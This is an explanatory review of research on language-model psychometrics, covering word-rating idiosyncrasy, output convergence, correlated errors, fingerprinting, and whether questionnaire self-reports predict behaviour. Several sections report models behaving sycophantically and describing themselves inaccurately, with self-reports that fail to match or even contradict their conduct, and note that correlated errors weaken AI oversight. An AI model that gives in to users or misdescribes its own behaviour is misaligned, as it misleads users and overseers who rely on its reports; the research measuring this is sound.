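Some of this disagreement may come from ambiguous or rare words, which isn't what people usually mean by individuality. If one model interprets "bat" as an animal and another interprets it as sports equipment, they will rate its sound and feel differently. A list of over 100,000 words also contains many rare ones, and a model's ratings of words it hasn't learned are guesses.

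### Does a model's idiosyncrasy hang together?

A model has an overall profile only if its deviations on one scale are related to its deviations on the others. To test this, Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's deviations on one scale from its own deviations on the other 13, and then from another model's deviations. They divided the variance explained by the model's own deviations by the average variance explained by other models' deviations. The average ratio ranged from 1.74 to 3.43 across the ten models, so each model's own deviations were the better predictor on average. With raw ratings instead of deviations, the ratio ranged from only 1.16 to 1.49.

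A model's own deviations on other scales thus best predict its deviations on a given scale. The ratio doesn't show how good the predictions are, since 6% divided by 2% and 60% divided by 20% both equal 3.

The test also helps with a weakness of the equation, which allows for only one response style, a uniform shift up or down. A model that tends to use the ends of the scale might rate two words 7 and 1 where another rates them 5 and 3. Both rank the words in the same order, but the equation counts their difference as idiosyncrasy. If models differed only in this way, all their deviations would be proportional to the same word effects. Another model's deviations would then predict as well as a model's own, and the ratios would be close to 1.

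The sample was also small, with ten models, and included no leading commercial model. Each scale had one prompt (two for valence), and as with questionnaires, a different wording might reproduce only part of the 16.9%. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the deviations persist when words appear in context, and whether they predict anything else a model does. For example, a model that rates "nurse" as unusually feminine might also write job advertisements differently from other models, but we can't tell from word ratings alone.

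### Why the two percentages do not conflict

Meyer and colleagues attributed 81% to 90% of the differences between models on personality scales to response bias. It is tempting to treat the 16.9% as the remainder, since the two figures happen to add up to about 100. But they divide different totals:

bias share = bias / (bias + trait)

idiosyncrasy share = idiosyncrasy / (word effect + bias + idiosyncrasy + noise)

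Kriegmair and Wulff's total includes all the variation. Meyer and colleagues' total includes only two sources of it, and leaves out the models' agreement about the items, random noise, and any reaction to a single item that isn't part of the trait.

Moreover, on a balanced questionnaire the trait would itself count as idiosyncrasy. An extraverted model agrees more than others with the forward-keyed items and less with the reverse-keyed ones, so its average answer doesn't shift, and the difference shows up only item by item. Both percentages can therefore come from the same data, as in this invented example:

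| Source of variation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Agreement among models about the items | 32% |
| Bias | 17% |
| Trait | 3% |
| Other reactions to particular items | 14% |
| Noise | 34% |

The bias share is 17/(17 + 3), or 85%, and the idiosyncrasy share is 3 + 14, or 17%. These models would differ little in the trait but a good deal in how they react to particular items.

Rating the word "thunder" for loudness is also a different task from describing oneself as talkative. Wulff co-wrote both papers, and Meyer and colleagues cite the word ratings as a first step toward measurements designed for models.

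### Different models, similar answers

Even in the word ratings, what the models shared explained almost twice as much variance as the differences between them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that models' free writing is also very similar. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, and measured how similar the answers were. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the similarity between two different models' answers to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models produced the same motto word for word.

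A similarity of 0.71 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11, are a poor baseline because they share no topic or format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured a better one, using answers to the same request that express different ideas. For example, a text comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief are both short metaphors about time. Such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lower end of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models.

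In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs of answers still exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the baseline pairs, which had different ideas. But this comparison used repeated answers from the same model, so it is weak evidence about similarity between models.

Schaeffer and colleagues' own data show convergence more plainly. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers included a river. People might favour rivers too, since the metaphor is very old, but Schaeffer and colleagues had no human answers they trusted to compare. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people on standard creativity tests. The models' responses were much more similar to one another than people's were, even after the researchers controlled for the structure of the responses, so the similarity is unlikely to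 come only from answering the same question.

### Shared mistakes

Accurate models agree on many questions because they are right, so agreement between them is more informative when they are wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%.

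Models can easily match more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of those who err and the other two attract 15% each, two unrelated respondents who both err will match about 54% of the time. Comparing more and less accurate models is more informative. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even after allowing for shared developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar ability from other developers.

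Shared errors reduce the value of asking several models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The votes of k models with an average correlation of r are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 therefore count as about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of those items may be hard for any respondent.

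On a test of Colombian law, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, so the models were far from interchangeable.

Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim:

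both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

In the formula, the p's are the two models' error rates on false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues estimated each model's verdicts from its internal activity and found an average correlation of 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, the formula implies that both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time when they are from the same family and 8.2% of the time when they are not. The gap in the actual data was smaller, 9.8% against 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' activity, models of different families made more joint errors than models of the same family.

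Test format also affects whether every model fails the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found some science questions that every model failed when it had to write its own answer. When the same questions were multiple-choice, there were almost none that every model failed.

### How models can be both alike and identifiable

Models can give mostly the same answers and still be easy to tell apart, because a few unusual answers can identify a model. Suppose 94 models answer simple questions such as "Name a smell". Each gives the same popular answer 90% of the time and an answer unique to that model the other 10%. Any two models would match on 81% of the questions. But the chance that a model gives no unique answers in a set of 40 is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so someone who knew each model's unique answers could identify the source of more than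 98% of such sets.

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested whether 94 real models could be told apart by their answers to 96 questions. The models tended to give the same answers, but one that answered "petrichor" where most answered "lavender" tended to do so again. Parikh recorded how often each model gave each answer, then assigned new answers to the model most likely to have produced them. With 40 one-word answers, this method identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. A simpler method that used only each model's most frequent answers reached 76% on a subset of the questions, so the rarer answers help a good deal in identifying a model.

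Removing what the models' answers have in common can make the models easier to recognise. For each prompt, Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers and subtracted that average from each one. Accuracy in identifying the model rose from 66.0% to 83.8%. The subtraction works much like removing the word effect from the word ratings.

Results from one study also suggest that models' answers overlap but can be partly told apart. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models on average. All 50 would come from one model if the models' answers never overlapped, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable.

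A classifier's mistakes can also show that two models resemble each other. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that separated ChatGPT from Grok with 97.7% accuracy. When they trained another without Grok's answers and then tested it on them, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT.

Convergence makes recognition harder in some conditions. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) describes it as a major obstacle to identifying the source of a single text without a list of candidates, whereas Parikh had a list and many answers.

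Parikh's method can also, to some extent, identify a model that has been given a persona. Telling 14 of the models "You are Ava, a friendly assistant" lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points, but with enough answers the method still identified them 91% of the time. Their favourite answers had hardly changed since the first round, weeks to three months earlier.

This is enough for some practical uses. Parikh checked 96 services that sell access to open models, and 92 gave answers that matched the model they advertised. One that claimed to offer Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was running Google's Gemma 4.

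## Do questionnaire scores predict behaviour?

Recognising a model by its answers does little to help predict what it will do next. A hospital choosing an assistant might want to know whether it will give in when a patient insists on something false. A questionnaire would be an easy way to find out if its scores predicted what the model would do in such situations. Psychologists call the degree to which a test score predicts something outside the test its predictive validity. This is part of what justifies treating a score as a measure of a trait. If people with high conscientiousness scores missed as many deadlines as everyone else, the scores would describe only how people fill in questionnaires.

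Researchers usually express predictive validity as a correlation, r, between the score and the behaviour. If both are normally distributed, the chance that the higher scorer of two respondents also shows more of the behaviour is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

In people, personality scores predict a particular act only slightly better than chance. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. At that correlation, the probability (P) that the higher scorer of two people also shows more of the behaviour is about 56%. People's stated intentions predict behaviour better, with a correlation of about 0.47 and a P of about 66%. A fair test of language models should compare them with these figures rather than with perfect prediction.

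### Experiments instead of questions

Cognitive psychology has a large stock of experiments that researchers can use to check questionnaire scores against behaviour. Many are easy to turn into text. The researcher describes a situation, the model picks an option, and the researcher adds the outcome to the prompt before the next round.

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) tested the model with classic experiments on decision-making, information search, deliberation and causal reasoning. GPT-3 did as well as people or better on problems told as short stories. It also beat people at a multi-armed bandit task, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines and has to learn which pay best. Some of its choices showed signs of planning from a model of which actions lead where. But it showed no sign of directed exploration, which means trying an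 option because one knows little about it, and it failed badly at causal reasoning.

Small changes to the short stories could also make GPT-3's answers badly wrong. The original problems are famous, so its training text may have included them and their answers. Whatever the cause, GPT-3's success on a published problem was a poor predictor of how it would handle a slightly different version, let alone a real decision.

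Later researchers turned such experiments into standard suites. *CogBench* (2024) put more than 35 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many variants of Llama 2, through seven experiments and computed ten behavioural metrics that can be compared with people's. *NeuReasoner* (2026), which uses the suite on newer models, explains that these metrics describe a model's strategy, whereas a performance score such as total reward describes how well the strategy worked. Two models might earn the same amount from the slot machines but have different behavioural profiles, because one tested the machines it knew least about and the other stuck with an early favourite.

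*NeuReasoner* tests Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so one set of weights can have two such profiles. *CogJev* (2026) introduces S1CogBench, the largest of these suites, with 24 tasks in ten domains. Three of the tasks have one version in which the model predicts what a person would do and another in which it makes its own choices. Keeping these apart is sensible, because a model could predict people well and still behave quite unlike them.

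A behavioural profile doesn't depend on self-report, but it needs validating too. Meyer and colleagues found response bias in gambling tasks as well as in questionnaires, and a model that explores a lot in slot-machine tasks may not be as thorough when it searches for a diagnosis.

### Self-reports checked against five tasks

*The Personality Illusion* compared models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour in experiments. The models completed a Big Five questionnaire and one on self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals).

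They first tested six small base models and their post-trained versions. Each model answered every item 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. Post-training reduced the variability of the Big Five scores by 40% and of the self-regulation scores by 45%. The post-trained models also scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. Their scores were correlated more like people's, in that self-regulation rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism.

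The researchers compared questionnaire scores with behaviour in 12 post-trained models, ranging from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights to Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used research on people to predict whether higher scores would go with more or less of each behaviour.

| Behaviour | What the model had to do | One pattern expected from people |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them | Extraverts take more risks |
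| Stereotyping | Match names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" | People with more self-regulation stereotype less |
| Overconfidence | Answer factual questions, half of them with invented things mixed in, and state its confidence | Extraverts are more overconfident |
| Inconsistency | Review each answer and state its confidence again | Conscientious people are more consistent |
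| Sycophancy | Answer a moral dilemma, then answer it again after a user takes the opposite view | Agreeable people give in more often |

Six traits, five tasks and 12 models gave up to 360 associations to test. About 24% were statistically significant, and of those, 52% were in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In the pooled data from the six small models, higher agreeableness scores went with significantly less sycophancy, but in the six large models they went with significantly more.

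The researchers then told the models to be agreeable, using three persona-writing methods from earlier studies. They tested how well a model's self-reported agreeableness and its sycophancy predicted whether it had received the persona. For self-reported agreeableness, the paper's main example gives a regression coefficient of β = 3.95, so each additional standard deviation multiplied the odds that the model had received the persona by about 52. For sycophancy, the coefficient was 0.03, which multiplied the odds by only 1.03.

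Those two numbers slightly overstate the contrast. The coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across the three ways of writing the persona, and was significant for at least one of them. But even a coefficient of 0.32 multiplies the odds by less than 1.4, so the persona changed what the models said about themselves far more than whether they gave in to users. A persona with strong self-regulation had no significant effect on risk-taking. Serapio-García and colleagues found that personas also affect the social media posts models write, but models write those posts in character, just as they answer the questionnaires.

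### What a humanlike result would look like

A humanlike respondent might not have done better than 24%. If a trait and a behaviour really correlated at 0.20, a sample as small as a model's 27 runs would produce a significant correlation only about 17% of the time. But about 99% of those significant correlations would be in the expected direction, so the 52% is more damaging than the 24%. The scores were related to behaviour more often than chance would produce, but the human meaning of the traits did not predict the direction of the relationship.

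Most of these tests compared runs of the same model, which is a weakness of the design. The questionnaire and the task took place in separate conversations that shared only their settings, such as the temperature and system prompt. The tests could therefore miss a link between agreeableness and sycophancy that exists between models but not within each one. The pooled analyses partly address this, but 12 models is a small sample for comparisons between models.

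Larger models seemed to match the human pattern more often. In the smaller Llama and Qwen models, between 43% and 50% of the associations had the same direction as in humans, counting those that were not significant. This rose to 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen3 235B was reliably above 50%. If the true correlation were 0.20, about 84% of associations measured over 27 runs would have the right direction, so Qwen3 235B did about as well as one could expect from a humanlike respondent. However, one success among 12 models could be luck, so the result needs to be replicated.

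A more basic objection is that psychologists validated these tasks on people, so the tasks may be poor measures of a model's conduct. A model has nothing at stake when it turns over imaginary cards. In the sycophancy task, no answer to the dilemma is objectively correct, so a model that changes its mind may be open to argument and not merely eager to please. The researchers defend their choice by arguing that developers often train models to do well on benchmarks but rarely on tasks like these, so the results are less likely to reflect such training.

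### Asking about the behaviour itself

Kocielnik and colleagues, much the same group, tested some of these replies in 2026. They suspected that the Big Five was too broad and that separate conversations made the test too hard. They compared the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behaviour, which psychologists use to predict a specific act from a person's attitude to it, the pressure they feel from others, their sense of control and their intention. For example, the new questions replaced an item about being cautious in general with one about intending to turn over cards carefully in this particular game.

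The 11 models included Claude 4.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 235B. The tasks again covered risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. In the first experiments, each model answered the questionnaire and did the task in one conversation, so it could see its earlier answers while it acted. The table shows the average within-model correlation between the most relevant of the new questions and the behaviour. The best Big Five trait reached a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07 on the first three tasks.

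| Task | Correlation with the new questions |
|---|---|
| Honesty (matching confidence to accuracy) | 0.67 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 |

Over the first three tasks, the average was 0.40, close to the figure for people's intentions. Big Five scores predicted behaviour no better than in the earlier study. Only three of their 88 correlations were significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance, and two of those were in the wrong direction. This gives little support to the idea that Qwen's earlier result reflected a humanlike personality, though Qwen had one of the strongest links between the new questions and behaviour.

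Kocielnik and colleagues count the negative correlation for implicit bias as a success for the theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But a company relying on the self-report would be misled, because the models that reported the firmest intention to avoid stereotypes on a given run produced more of them.

The agreement within a conversation also has a simpler explanation than a stable disposition. The researchers worded each task around two opposite policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains, and models tended to adopt a policy just because they had been asked to evaluate it. The questionnaire therefore changed some of the behaviour it was supposed to predict.

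When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, the link between scores and behaviour disappeared for most models. It survived for implicit bias, where a model's behaviour was almost the same in every conversation, and to some extent for honesty. It broke down for sycophancy, where a model that gave in more in one conversation did not give in more in the next under matching settings, so no questionnaire could have predicted that variation. Personas made the self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not make behaviour match them.

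Newer models did not always do better. Within one conversation, the average correlation was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku but −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose behaviour often went against its stated attitudes and intentions. A safety team could use questions like these to check whether a model does what it says within a conversation, but they would have to test the behaviour to learn how the model will treat the next user in a new conversation.

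### Twenty-five models and 151 human raters

If self-reports fail to predict models' behaviour because the Big Five was designed to describe people, questions about models' own habits should predict it better. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tested this by comparing different models, which avoids having to find a trait in a single model's fluctuations.

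The study collected 2,500 answers to 20 ordinary requests, five from each model for each request. The requests invited the relevant behaviour without requiring it. Then 151 people rated a sample of 300 answers on the five factors found in the questionnaire, and three AI judges rated all 2,500. The people and the AI judges agreed fairly well about which models showed more of each behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' own questionnaire scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings.

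Noisy ratings lower any correlation, so the study estimated how high it could have gone. Even a perfect questionnaire cannot correlate with the ratings by more than the square root of their reliability:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the ratings)

For guardedness, meaning caution and a readiness to refuse, the reliability was 0.62, so the highest possible correlation was about 0.79. The actual correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick's questionnaire score for guardedness was slightly below average, but the raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's questionnaire score was far lower than most models' scores, but the raters found it slightly more guarded than most.

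Verbosity was a partial exception. Questionnaire scores for verbosity had a correlation of 0.40 with the human ratings, and the highest correlation possible was about 0.56 because the ratings had a reliability of only 0.31. The scores had a correlation of just 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote. The raters may have noticed unrequested additions more than length.

With only 25 models, the correlation for any one factor is imprecise. For verbosity, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. The interval for the average correlation across all five factors was narrower, from −0.07 to 0.18. The weak correlation found between broad traits and single acts in people is just outside that interval. But it was reasonable to expect a much stronger correlation here, because the questionnaire asked about the same habits that the raters scored, and each model's rating combined dozens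 of judgements.

Replacing the human vocabulary in the questionnaires did not close the gap between scores and behaviour, so that vocabulary is not the only problem. A more likely explanation is that post-training teaches a model how an assistant should describe itself, and separately teaches it how to answer requests.

### Scoring conduct directly

Researchers who distrust self-reports can leave them out and score what models do. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, define a personality trait as any characteristic that distinguishes one model's responses from others' and isn't usually considered a capability. Their software compares two answers to the same request and asks an AI annotator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is more confident, more polite, more verbose and so on. It then computes

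strength = κ × relevance

where relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator chose one answer over the other, and κ (Cohen's kappa) measures how often it chose the target model's answer, corrected for chance. Suppose the annotator finds a difference in verbosity in 400 of 500 pairs and picks the target model in 340 of them. Relevance is 0.8. The target's share is 0.85 and chance is 0.5, so κ is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7, and the strength is 0.56. The maximum is 1, and a negative value means that the target shows less of the trait than the model it is compared with.

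Findeis and colleagues compared six models with GPT-4o on 500 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.70 for verbosity and 0.69 for bold and italic text, while GPT-5 scored −0.21 and −0.65. These differences are large and easy to check by reading the answers, but most concern style, so a hospital could not use them to judge whether a model gives in to a patient.

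The same software can show which traits people prefer in a model's answers. Voters on Chatbot Arena tended to prefer structured, verbose and confident answers, although they preferred concise ones for professional emails. In PRISM, a collection of conversations on controversial and value-laden topics, people also favoured politeness. These results describe the voters' values and tastes, which may later shape a model if its developer trains it on their votes.

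Other projects score behaviour with more serious consequences. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) had an AI judge score 18 models against rubrics, including one for sycophancy, and found that the models had become more alike in core reasoning than in how they treat users. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues simulated 48,540 conversations with ten models and had an AI judge check for 809 kinds of helpful or harmful behaviour. On average, the models showed the helpful behaviours in 68.7% of the evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. The best and worst models were 38.6 percentage points apart at avoiding harm, but only 15.9 points apart at being helpful.

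All of these scores depend on the AI judge. In ImpactBench, the majority of the human experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Findeis and colleagues also report good agreement with human judgement, but one of the researchers made the human annotations. In the study of 25 models, however, the AI judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant, but a researcher who used only AI judges would have concluded that the self-reports were valid.

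Scoring behaviour directly is still simpler than using a questionnaire, because it doesn't require inferring a model's behaviour from what the model says about it. A sample of a model's answers to medical questions is evidence of how it will answer similar ones, whether or not it has an underlying trait. Predicting its behaviour in different situations is harder. ImpactBench's rankings changed with the benchmark, the user's age and the weight given to each behaviour, so a model's overall rank is a poor substitute for its result on the behaviour that matters to a particular user.

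A score can also fail to predict behaviour because the model people use is not the one that was tested. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick to the public but entered a different, experimental version in Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared the two on the same requests. Relative to the public version, the Arena version scored 0.97 for verbosity and 0.95 for enthusiasm, where the maximum is 1. People who chose Maverick for its manner on Chatbot Arena would have downloaded a model that behaved quite differently.

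## What counts as one individual, and what differences between models can explain

Most of the traits and factors in this research come from comparing many models. Such a comparison can show that models differ along some dimension, such as agreeableness or general ability, but it cannot show that anything inside a single model corresponds to that dimension. The same limit applies when psychologists derive traits by comparing many people.

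### Fast typists and hurried typists

Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, illustrate it with typing. People who type faster usually make fewer errors, because good typists are both quicker and more accurate. But a typist who has to hurry makes more errors. These invented figures show how both can be true:

| Typist | Normal pace (words a minute) | Errors per page | Hurried pace (words a minute) | Errors per page |
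|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 6 | 50 | 9 |
| B | 60 | 4 | 70 | 7 |
| C | 80 | 2 | 90 | 5 |

The faster typists make fewer errors whether or not they hurry, but each typist makes three more errors per page when hurrying. Pooling all six measurements, ignoring who produced them, would give a correlation of −0.51 between speed and errors, which describes neither the differences between typists nor the effect of hurrying on any of them.

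Real data show similar mismatches. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes work by Fisher and colleagues on six samples. When they compared people with one another, fear and avoidance always correlated positively. Within individuals, the correlation varied much more, and a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

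Molenaar (2004), in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science*, argued that psychology had neglected the individual for this reason. He borrowed the concept of ergodicity from physics to explain when results about a population also hold for its members. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, set out two conditions for ergodicity. The process has to be stationary, meaning its averages, variances and correlations don't change over time. The population also has to be homogeneous, with the same figures for every member.

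A trained model meets the first condition better than any person does, because its weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. But models as a group fail the second condition whenever their average scores differ. So the evidence that models have distinct profiles is also evidence that researchers cannot simply infer the structure of one model from a comparison of many.

### Einstein's intelligence

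*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) applies this reasoning to the traits that psychologists infer from test scores. Its example is the claim that Einstein could not have come up with E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence. The statistical model behind an intelligence test explains why Einstein scores higher than another person, but it treats Einstein's own intelligence as a constant. A cause has to vary with its effect, so the model gives no grounds for saying that Einstein's intelligence caused his answers.

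They describe how Einstein might continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads it, holds it in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence is not one of these steps. Two people with the same score may also fail the same item for different reasons, one because he forgets patterns and the other because he has trouble rotating shapes in his head.

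Height describes both a change in one person and a difference between people. Platform shoes would help Einstein reach a high shelf just as replacing him with a taller man would. Borsboom and colleagues argue that psychologists must demonstrate, rather than assume, that this also holds for intelligence or extraversion. A well-fitting factor model doesn't demonstrate it. Molenaar and colleagues simulated a population in which some individuals had one factor, others two, and so on, and a model with only one or two factors still fitted the differences between them very well.

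Borsboom and colleagues distinguish three kinds of trait. A locally homogeneous trait, which mood might be, has the same structure within each individual as between individuals. A locally heterogeneous trait has a clear structure between individuals but a different structure within each. A locally irrelevant trait, such as a perfectly stable one, distinguishes individuals but explains no variation within any individual.

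A table of models and scores can show how language models differ on a trait, but not whether the trait exists as a unit inside any of them. Ilić and Gignac's general factor, for example, doesn't show that any model uses one general ability for both algebra and history. The five factors in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reappeared almost unchanged when the analysis used only each model's average answer to each item, which removes all variation within models. This supports the factors as descriptions of how models differ, but it can't show whether any model contains a single unit corresponding to, for example, guardedness.

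Not everyone accepts such a sharp separation. Weinberger argued in 2015 that a latent trait can be a cause only if it acts within individuals. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credited the argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind using such traits. Borsboom and Haslbeck add that comparisons between people can still rule out theories about what happens within them. Much of the evidence that smoking causes cancer came from comparing smokers with non-smokers. Similarly, the strong correlations between benchmarks count against any theory that developers improve one skill at a time. But they are compatible with both of Epoch AI's explanations: a single deep ability, or many abilities that developers train together.

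### What repeated tests of one model could show

Suppose people of John's ability pass an item 70% of the time. Each of them might have a 70% chance of passing, or 70% of them might always pass while the rest always fail. To find out which is true, a psychologist would have to give John the same item many times and wipe his memory after each attempt. According to Borsboom and colleagues, the assumption that a test model holds within each person is untestable because it refers to such "brainwashing" between attempts.

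The experiment is easy to run on a language model. Each new conversation starts from the same weights with no memory of the last one, so repeating an item thirty times would distinguish a model that passes about 70% of the time from one that always passes or always fails. Researchers can also alter the weights or the network's internal activity and run the test again. The objection from human psychology therefore identifies a gap in the evidence about models, but researchers can fill it.

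Simply rerunning the items won't fill this gap, however. In the study of 25 models, every item went into a fresh conversation, so a model's answers from the same run are no more related to each other than answers from different runs. Because the random draws are independent, a factor analysis of reruns from one model should find no factors, whatever the model is like.

To study structure within one model, a researcher has to change something, for example by adding a system prompt, training the model further or directly altering the network's internal activity. If guardedness is a trait within the model, a change that makes it more cautious about medical questions should also make it more cautious in areas that the change didn't address. Neutral changes in wording should have much less effect. The behaviours that move together within one model should also be the same ones that go together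 across models. Without this last result, the trait within the model and the factor between models could be different things with the same name.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) contains a large part of such a study. It started from three base models and made between 73 and 89 variants of each, using system prompts, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A separate factor analysis of each model's variants found three groups of traits that tended to change together. To compare the factors across the three models, the study used Tucker's congruence coefficient:

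φ = Σ(aᵢ × bᵢ) / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the loadings of trait i on the two factors. A value of 1 means the loadings have the same pattern, and psychometricians usually treat two factors as the same if the value is 0.85 or more. All three factors reached at least 0.92 in every model, while random data exceeded 0.58 only 5% of the time. This is good evidence that pushing a model changes several traits at once, and that the three models respond similarly. Comparing these factors with those that distinguish released models would show whether the two structures match.

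Other results suggest less uniformity. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) ran a separate factor analysis on each of five models' answers to a survey about how students manage their own learning. The theory behind the survey has five factors, but the analysis of GPT's answers used six, and in Claude's answers three of the five merged into one. If the same is true of other attributes, a single structure averaged across models would misdescribe most of them.

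Changing a prompt without changing its meaning can also have a large effect on the answers, at least in small models. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave two personality questionnaires to 13 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They combined five different personas with five equivalent versions each of the persona description, the task instruction, the item and the symbols for the answer options. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item did. For a substantial share of items, these equivalent versions accounted for more of the explained variation than the personas did. If a researcher varied only the prompt, a factor analysis of the answers could therefore produce factors that reflect the prompt's format.

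### Weights, conversations, personas and products

All these studies rely on an unexamined assumption about what counts as a single model. In the October 2026 study, for example, variants with a new system prompt have the same weights as the original, but fine-tuned variants have different weights. If the weights are the individual, the prompted variants are the same individual in different circumstances, and the fine-tuned variants are different individuals.

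Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider which parts of a language model, if any, should count as a mind. Their arguments also bear on what a psychometric test describes. The trained weights are the easiest candidate to identify, since two copies either match or they don't. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects them, partly because the same weights produce very different behaviour in different contexts. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may move between data centres and one chip may serve many conversations at once.

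Chalmers and others therefore prefer to count something closer to a single running conversation as the individual. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little to make a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also uses stored results from processing earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, predicting what follows token 101 draws on 64,000 links to these results (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for each of 100 earlier tokens).

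Some of what the network carries forward resembles a plan. When Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If a company switched the conversation to a different model halfway through the line, the new model would read the text so far but build its own internal state, and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a change of model brings a new mind, if there are minds here at all, even though the user sees one continuous conversation.

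### Role play and personas

Another approach starts from the characters in a model's text. In *Role play with large language models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) described models as able to play many characters. The same weights can produce a knowledgeable doctor or a Shakespearean villain, depending on the prompt. On this view, a personality score describes the character that the prompt and the training have produced. Beckmann and Butlin note that this view can seem to leave no individual at all, because the model is too unlike a person and the characters are too short-lived.

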